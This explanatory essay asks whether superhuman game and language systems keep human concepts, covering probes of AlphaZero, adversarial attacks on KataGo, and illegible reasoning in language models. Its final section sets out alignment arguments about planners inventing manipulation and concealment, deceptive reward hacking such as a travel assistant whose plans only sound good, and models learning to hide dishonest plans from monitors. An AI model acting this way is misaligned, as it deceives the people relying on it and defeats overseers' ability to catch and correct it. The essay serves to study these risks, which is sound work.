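Planning from a description works only if the system understands the words roughly as the writer meant them. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee this, because it rewards a winning move or a correct answer whatever concepts led to it. Training might therefore gradually replace human concepts with others that work better. The system would then plan better but be harder to instruct and check.

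Board games are a good place to look for human-like concepts in superhuman systems, because programs clearly play them better than people do. AlphaZero is especially useful because it learned chess only by playing itself, so any human concepts in its network came from the game and not from human players.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that chess players use. They treated each concept as a rule that assigns a number to a position. A simple rule gives 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Others score how freely the pieces can move or how safe the king is. The researchers wrote 116 of the rules and took the rest from an older version of Stockfish.

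They then trained simple probes to calculate each concept from the activations z of a single layer:

g(z) = w · z + b

Training adjusted only w and b, and left AlphaZero's own network unchanged. It used up to 100,000 positions from human games. The researchers then tested the probe on other positions, scoring it with

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

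The probe is deliberately simple, because a more powerful one might compute the concept itself. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on the bare board position, on an untrained network, and to predict random numbers instead of the concept. Probes for many concepts did much better on the trained network than on the bare board or the untrained network, and those for random numbers scored zero. Training had therefore made information about these concepts much easier to read.

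From about AlphaZero's tenth layer onwards, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. When the researchers estimated how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's value for a position, the estimates settled close to the piece values beginners learn.

A second training run produced much the same pattern of concepts, although playing style could differ greatly between runs. In one well-known opening, one AlphaZero run gave a 93% probability to a reply that another gave 5.5%. Playing chess well seems to favour certain concepts, but strong players can use them differently.

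Some of AlphaZero's concepts may also have become less human-like as it grew stronger. Stockfish's scores for threats and for material (the pieces each side has) became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers, perhaps because AlphaZero came to value threats and pieces differently from Stockfish's programmers. But it may instead have used this information in its early layers and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a simple probe can't detect. Stockfish's formulas are also only one version of the human concepts, and no grandmaster would agree with all of them.

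A probe can't show that the network uses a concept, either. The probe may be detecting something that merely tends to accompany the concept, as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in a longer preprint of the study. This is difficult to test by changing the position, because chess concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger also puts the king in check.

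Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, changed the activations of AlphaZero's network instead. They used puzzles grouped by strategic themes familiar to people to find a direction in the activations for each theme, then shifted the activations slightly in that direction. The network then solved more of the puzzles on that theme, so at least some human concepts affect its moves.

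However, the positions used for probing all came from human games. If AlphaZero's concept of king safety matches ours in ordinary positions but not in strange ones, these tests would not detect the difference.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero might also have concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for some and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players, all current or former world champions. They found the concepts as follows:

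1. They compared two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other (a large gap at that level), and picked positions where the two disagreed about the best move. Whatever separated them was something AlphaZero had learned late.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. They looked for a list of numbers v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. The list v represents a candidate concept, something that the preferred line has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.
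3. They tested whether the concept could be taught. The pupil was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It studied some of these positions and then faced new ones. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They checked for novelty by trying to rebuild v from AlphaZero's activations on its own games and from its activations on grandmasters' games. They kept v only if its own games always gave the better match, which removed another 27.1% of what was left.

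Each grandmaster first received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts and tried to find AlphaZero's move. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, without any description of the concepts, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

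Together, their score rose from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in front of the king. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn. AlphaZero then moved the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

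The improvement is less certain than Schut and colleagues suggest. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, and that much variation implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still unlikely to be luck alone, but the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves in general, as the researchers acknowledge. They ruled this out for the computer pupil by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less, but they didn't run the same comparison with grandmasters.

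It is also unclear how new the concepts were. An idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use would pass the novelty test, and the players found a quarter of the moves before any teaching. Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero mostly combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways and weights them differently. For example, people learn early to bring the king to safety, but AlphaZero will leave it in the centre or push the pawns in front of it when space and active pieces matter more. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle of this kind before the lesson but missed the move in another afterwards.

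This drift is mild. At the highest level of chess, the machine's concepts seem to overlap a good deal with people's, and experts can apparently learn some of the rest from a few examples. But these experts are among the best players in the world, and someone giving instructions to a superhuman planner usually wouldn't have comparable expertise.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Go programs have the opposite problem, because they misjudge something that ordinary players understand. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs can beat the adversary. Its strategy also worked on other superhuman programs the adversary had not trained against, and a strong human player could learn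 the strategy and win consistently without a computer's help.

The trick exploits one of the most basic ideas in Go. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points and the opponent can't fill both at once. The adversary places some stones where KataGo will surround them with a ring of its own stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a huge group. A human player can see the danger by counting the empty points next to the ring.

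KataGo must judge very accurately which groups are alive in ordinary games, or it could not beat professionals. But conceptual understanding also requires applying an idea correctly in unfamiliar cases. Rings like these are probably rare when KataGo plays itself, so training would have done little to correct the error. The network's design may also have contributed. McGrath and colleagues explain that AlphaZero's network combines information from neighbouring squares at each layer, so it needs several layers to follow a bishop's diagonal across a chessboard. A network that judges a group piece by piece like this might go wrong when the group forms a ring.

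Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They examined a version of KataGo that had trained on hand-made examples of the trick, trained another version repeatedly against new adversaries, and built a Go program with a different kind of network, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but adversaries trained specifically to beat them defeated all three. Most of the reliable attacks were new variations on the ring. Because the program with the new kind of network was also vulnerable, the old network design can't be the whole explanation.

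People have blind spots too, as the grandmasters' missed sacrifices show. But a Go player who has lost a ring of stones once can understand why and watch for the next one, whatever its shape. KataGo needed many more examples and still did not learn the general idea.

These results show that superhuman performance is poor evidence that a system shares a concept with us, even one as simple as a living group. Almost every ordinary game would have suggested that KataGo shared that concept. The results do not show that superhuman training destroys human concepts, because KataGo had none to begin with.

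### What reinforcement learning does to a language model

A language model, by contrast, starts with concepts learned from human writing. Training that rewards results could gradually erode them, and the effect might appear in the model's writing or in its knowledge.

A model's written reasoning can become less readable, and R1-Zero's mixing of languages was an early example. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models and found that reinforcement learning often made their reasoning hard for both people and other models to follow, although their final answers remained clear. Anthropic's Claude was the exception. When models could use only the readable parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell sharply, so the unreadable parts seem to have helped somewhat. But when Jose sampled several attempts at the same question, the less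 readable ones were no more likely to be right.

That last result makes it doubtful that the strange text reflects better concepts. Some of it may be a habit that training never discouraged, because the reward depended on the answer. The exception also suggests that good reasoning can stay readable. But the trend has persisted, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported that its models' reasoning had become harder to monitor.

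Unreadable reasoning can still rest on ordinary concepts. Astra invented a shorthand for the ARC-AGI-3 games, much as a chess player writes "Bg5" for a bishop move. Anyone who learned it could presumably follow the reasoning. QUEEN's explanations of strong moves, by contrast, were fluent but often used chess concepts poorly.

The evidence on knowledge is more reassuring. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with training on examples of correct answers as ways to teach a model a new task. When both methods taught the task equally well, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Models forgot more when their answers on the new task moved further from those they gave before training. Reinforcement learning tends to move answers less because it strengthens ones the model already produces.

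Other results suggest the same. The open model that Liu and colleagues trained to play chess retained its programming and mathematics skills, and Astra still nearly always gives familiar terms their normal meaning unless a prompt redefines them.

None of this rules out subtler changes. A model can keep its factual knowledge while drawing the boundaries of a concept differently, and the Potemkin study showed that a correct definition reveals little about those boundaries. A direct test would be to have the same model pick the odd one out, or rate how typical various birds are, before and after reinforcement learning. If its answers became less like people's as its planning improved, its concepts would be getting less human-like. The KataGo results suggest that the test should include very unusual cases, because a change might not show up in ordinary ones.

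### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems pursue what people actually want. Many of its concerns apply only to a system that both understands people and plans well. MuZero can't deceive anyone because it has no concept of a person, and GPT-3 could write about deception but not carry out a long plan.

In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky argued that a general planner would find ways to manipulate people even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. "It invents the strategy de novo by imagining the results," he wrote. Manipulation is useful for many goals, so a planner with an accurate model of people should discover it whatever it is trying to achieve. MuZero's search finds unfamiliar moves in much the same way.

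Yudkowsky thought that training the system not to manipulate people might not help. He compared it to teaching a young AI that 2 + 2 = 5 in certain contexts. If developers then made the AI far more capable, its general grasp of arithmetic would probably override the special case. Similarly, he expected the system's general skill at getting results to override a rule against manipulation that it had learned while too weak to fool anyone.

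An anonymous participant in the chat agreed that such a system would invent strategies, but thought that its goals would determine whether it used them against its makers. Manipulating its developers would conflict with most of what they asked it to do. It would also be one of the more obvious faults, so the developers would probably notice and correct it in weaker versions. A system might need more than superficial corrections to be useful at all on complex problems.

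Yudkowsky replied that concealment is also useful for many goals, so a capable system might hide the fault its developers were looking for. They also could not retrain it after a mistake that killed them. His reply answers the claim that people would notice in time, but only for a system that already has a goal worth hiding. It does not show that training would produce such a goal.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, questioned the argument on different grounds. In a transcribed conversation with Yudkowsky, he accepted that a great deal of consequentialism would be dangerous. Consequentialism here means choosing actions for their results. But Ngo expected real systems to be messier than the abstraction. Yudkowsky answered that a simple pattern can carry over to very different situations, even inside something as complicated as a brain. KataGo gives Ngo's view some support. It was good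 at working out consequences, yet it kept a mistaken idea of which groups were alive, even when the mistake lost it the game. Still, a planner with uneven abilities is not necessarily safe, and KataGo beats nearly everyone.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain how a system could have a goal that its developers did not intend. They say that a trained system has goals of its own if it meets three conditions:

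- It represents outcomes that its behaviour could influence.
- It represents predictions about which plans would lead to which outcomes.
- It consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will lead to particular outcomes.

They cite the human chess concepts found in AlphaZero as early evidence that networks can develop the kind of representations these conditions require. A system that combined human-like concepts with superhuman planning would come close to meeting the first two conditions. The definition does not specify which outcomes such a system would favour.

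Ngo and colleagues argue that training favours whichever goal is most consistently associated with reward, which may not be the goal people want. In one experiment they describe, other researchers rewarded a system for collecting keys and using them to open boxes, in a game with more boxes than keys. When they tested it with more keys than boxes, it went on skilfully collecting keys it could not use. In another, people rewarded a simulated claw for appearing to grasp a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera.

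Ngo and colleagues are more concerned about a system that, unlike the claw, can predict what its supervisors will look for. Suppose travellers rate a travel assistant when they read its plan, before they set out. The assistant needs a good understanding of the family to find a route that suits the father. It could use the same understanding to write a plan that only sounds comfortable, and the rating would be just as high. Such a system might behave as intended most of the time and exploit the rating only where it predicted that nobody would notice, which Ngo and colleagues call deceptive reward hacking. They acknowledged in 2022 that many of the properties they discussed had not been clearly demonstrated or had appeared only in early forms.

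Human-like concepts would therefore make a planner less likely to misunderstand "safe" in an unusual case, the way KataGo misjudges a ring of stones, but they would not give it the goal of keeping people safe.

Readable reasoning might expose the second kind of failure, because a person could see the assistant considering how to make a bad route sound good. However, Ngo and colleagues warn that when supervisors penalise the misbehaviour they catch, they can't easily tell whether the system has improved or has learned to be more careful. Likewise, if developers punish a model whenever it writes down a dishonest plan, they may teach it to carry out such plans without writing them down.
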